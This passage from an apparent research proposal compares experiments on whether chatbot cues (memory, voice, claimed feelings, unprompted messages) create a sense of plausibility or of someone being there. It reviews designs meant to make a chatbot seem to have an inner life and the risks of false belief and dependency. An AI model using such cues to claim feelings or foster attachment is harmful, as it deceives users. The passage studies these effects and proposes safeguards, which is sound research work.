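In this example, most people who were matching how real the exchange felt were satisfied with memory and fit to role, without the voice. Most people who were matching the sense that someone was there wanted memory and the voice. Memory mattered to both groups, as expected, since it seems to contribute both to coherence and to the sense that someone is there.

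Some of these probabilities are nearly useless. Only four people in the "someone there" group reached the configuration with memory and role, and they did so by choosing to switch on those cues. The 25% may therefore reflect these four people more than the configuration. Starting some trials with two randomly chosen cues already on would fix this, because people with varied preferences would then judge each pair.

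A third group should match "how well made the program seemed". If it ends at the same configurations as the "how real" group, the "how real" group may have been judging only quality, as participants may have done with the lighting in the 2010 experiment.

### Results that would count against the distinction

If both instructions led people to the same configurations, that would be evidence against the distinction. With 60 people per group, though, finding no difference would be weak evidence. If half of each group ended with memory and role, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −18 to +18 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 190 people per group. The researchers should decide before they start how small a difference they will count as none.

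Evidence that the two rating scales measure the same feeling would also count against the distinction. A high correlation between them isn't enough, since plausibility may contribute to social presence. The effects of the cues are more informative. In the worked example, coherence had 4.6 times as large an effect on plausibility as company did (23 points against 5), but only about 0.6 times as large an effect on social presence (14 against 24). If company had raised social presence by only 3 points, the ratio would have been about 4.6 on both scales, as we would expect if they measured a single feeling. If a statistical model with one underlying feeling also fitted the answers as well as a model with two, there would be little reason to distinguish two illusions in chatbots.

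Neither result would be very informative if participants hadn't noticed the cues. For example, people who never realised that the avatar had forgotten their answers would not have experienced low coherence.

The illusions could also turn out to be distinct without the distinction having any practical use. If people who felt more of either one were equally likely to disclose secrets, believe the avatar had a mind and follow wrong advice, a designer would gain nothing by knowing which illusion a cue produces.

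### Two rival proposals

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) proposes a "reverse mirror test". It adapts the test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror to examine whether people see too much of themselves in a chatbot. Participants would meet the same model through four interfaces. One suppresses the word "I", another allows it, a third adds a continuing autobiography, and the last encourages talk of uncertainty, fear and self-reflection. If people rate some versions as more conscious than others, the interface must be responsible.

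A second part of the test would keep the conversation the same and change how the chatbot runs. Under Khadangi's theory, a system is a candidate for consciousness only if its choices shape the later choices of the same continuous process, in a way that no copy could take over. One version of the chatbot would therefore run as a series of disposable processes with memory stored elsewhere, and the other would keep learning in ways that permanently changed it.

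Khadangi writes that the diagnosis of projection would be much weaker if people ignored the surface signs and reliably tracked the hidden changes. But people could hardly track a hidden change that leaves the conversation the same. In 12 trials in Khadangi's own experiments, for example, a new process took over from a saved state after the original had stopped, and it reproduced the original's computation exactly, so no user could have noticed. A study would be more informative if it told participants truthfully which machinery they are talking to and measured whether this affects their ratings more than the word "I" does.

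The reverse mirror test can help show whether people's attributions follow any of the system's real properties, which the factorial design can't do because it never changes the system. But the reverse mirror test mostly varies company cues and has one main outcome, attributed consciousness, so a higher rating could come from either illusion or from neither.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, has nearly the opposite aim, which is to work out how to build a chatbot that seems to have an inner life. The July paper reports no data from participants. It proposes four "stances" that people take as signs of a mind:

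- **Time:** the chatbot has its own daily rhythm and seems to exist between conversations.
- **Truth:** it admits doubt and changes its mind.
- **Entropy:** it varies what it says while staying in character.
- **Love:** it is partial to this particular user.

Users would notice these stances in what the chatbot writes, its initiative (such as unprompted messages) and its cadence (such as an afterthought that arrives a moment later). Cochinescu did not derive the list from data and expects that experiments may shorten it.

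Of the stances, love mostly adds company and staying in character mostly adds coherence, but initiative could add either. An unprompted question about Tuesday's interview supports plausibility because it refers to the man personally, and supports social presence because it suggests that somebody has been thinking about him. Cochinescu predicts that initiative will make people attribute more of a mind to a chatbot, and plans to measure social presence as a possible explanation, but not plausibility. Even if the prediction came true, the experiment wouldn't show which illusion was responsible. The prediction may be wrong, since Cochinescu also cites a study of virtual-world characters in which self-motivated action didn't make them more believable.

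The boldest of the paper's six predictions is that the four stances together will have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The worked example includes such a result, a 6-point interaction for stated belief. The closest real evidence is against the prediction. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the two sets of cues added up without an interaction, though the experiment measured how humanlike the chatbot seemed rather than stated belief.

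The factorial design should take two precautions from Cochinescu. A better memory also makes an avatar more useful, so the researchers should measure how well each version does its job. They also shouldn't adjust the main results for conversation length, because a cue may lead people to attribute a mind to the avatar partly by keeping them talking.

### Inducing attachment and false belief

The study would try to make people feel that somebody is there, and it might leave some of them believing it. Ferrario and colleagues describe the view that imitated empathy becomes deceptive when it invites users to treat it as genuine concern. The interviewer's line "I felt for you when you told me that" comes close to doing this. Cochinescu's rules would forbid the line, because they bar a chatbot from claiming feelings that nobody can substantiate. The researchers could drop the talk of feelings and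 keep the voice and face, but they would lose one of the cues that most often made Claude seem conscious in Kang and colleagues' experiment. It seems better to tell everyone at the start that the interviewer is a character and that the researchers wrote some of its lines. The disclosure might weaken the effect, but it is true and would apply equally to all four versions.

The length of the study matters more. Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot for a month instead of a distant one. If the company cues had the same effect, a month-long version with 1,200 people, half of them in the high-company conditions, would produce about 26 additional cases. The classification isn't a diagnosis and the estimate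 is uncertain (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test), but the risk is still a reason to begin with a single session. Kirk and colleagues detected no change in beliefs about AI consciousness after one session, so researchers who want to study belief may have to run the longer version and accept some risk of attachment. They should have results from the short version first.

A longer trial would need safeguards like those of Kirk and colleagues, who gave participants a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, weekly debriefings, and, at the end, advice about relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Cochinescu also rules out such designs for people in acute crisis or with signs of compulsive dependence, and requires independent ethics review of any study. Independent review matters for Cochinescu's own planned experiment because it would run on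 a companion app that Cochinescu operates.

Wrong advice can do harm after the session ends. If the avatar told the man to name a salary first, he might do so at his real interview the following week. Advice about an invented company avoids this. Participants could also read beforehand that the avatar makes mistakes, which would probably reduce over-trust in all four versions but still allow a fair comparison between them.

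Cochinescu also proposes that designers explain to users how a cue works and abandon the cue if its effect then disappears. The rule wrongly assumes that if an effect survives the explanation, and so doesn't depend on concealment, users are going along with it willingly. People who jump back from a virtual cube know what it is, but they don't jump willingly. An effect that survives an explanation may be more worrying, because telling people about it won't protect them.

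The debriefing has to address whether the avatar has feelings, a question researchers can't honestly claim to have settled. But they can show each participant the other three versions and explain that the same model wrote the lines for all of them. A participant who believed the avatar had feelings because of its voice would then know that the researchers had added the voice, and that it was no evidence of what the model feels.
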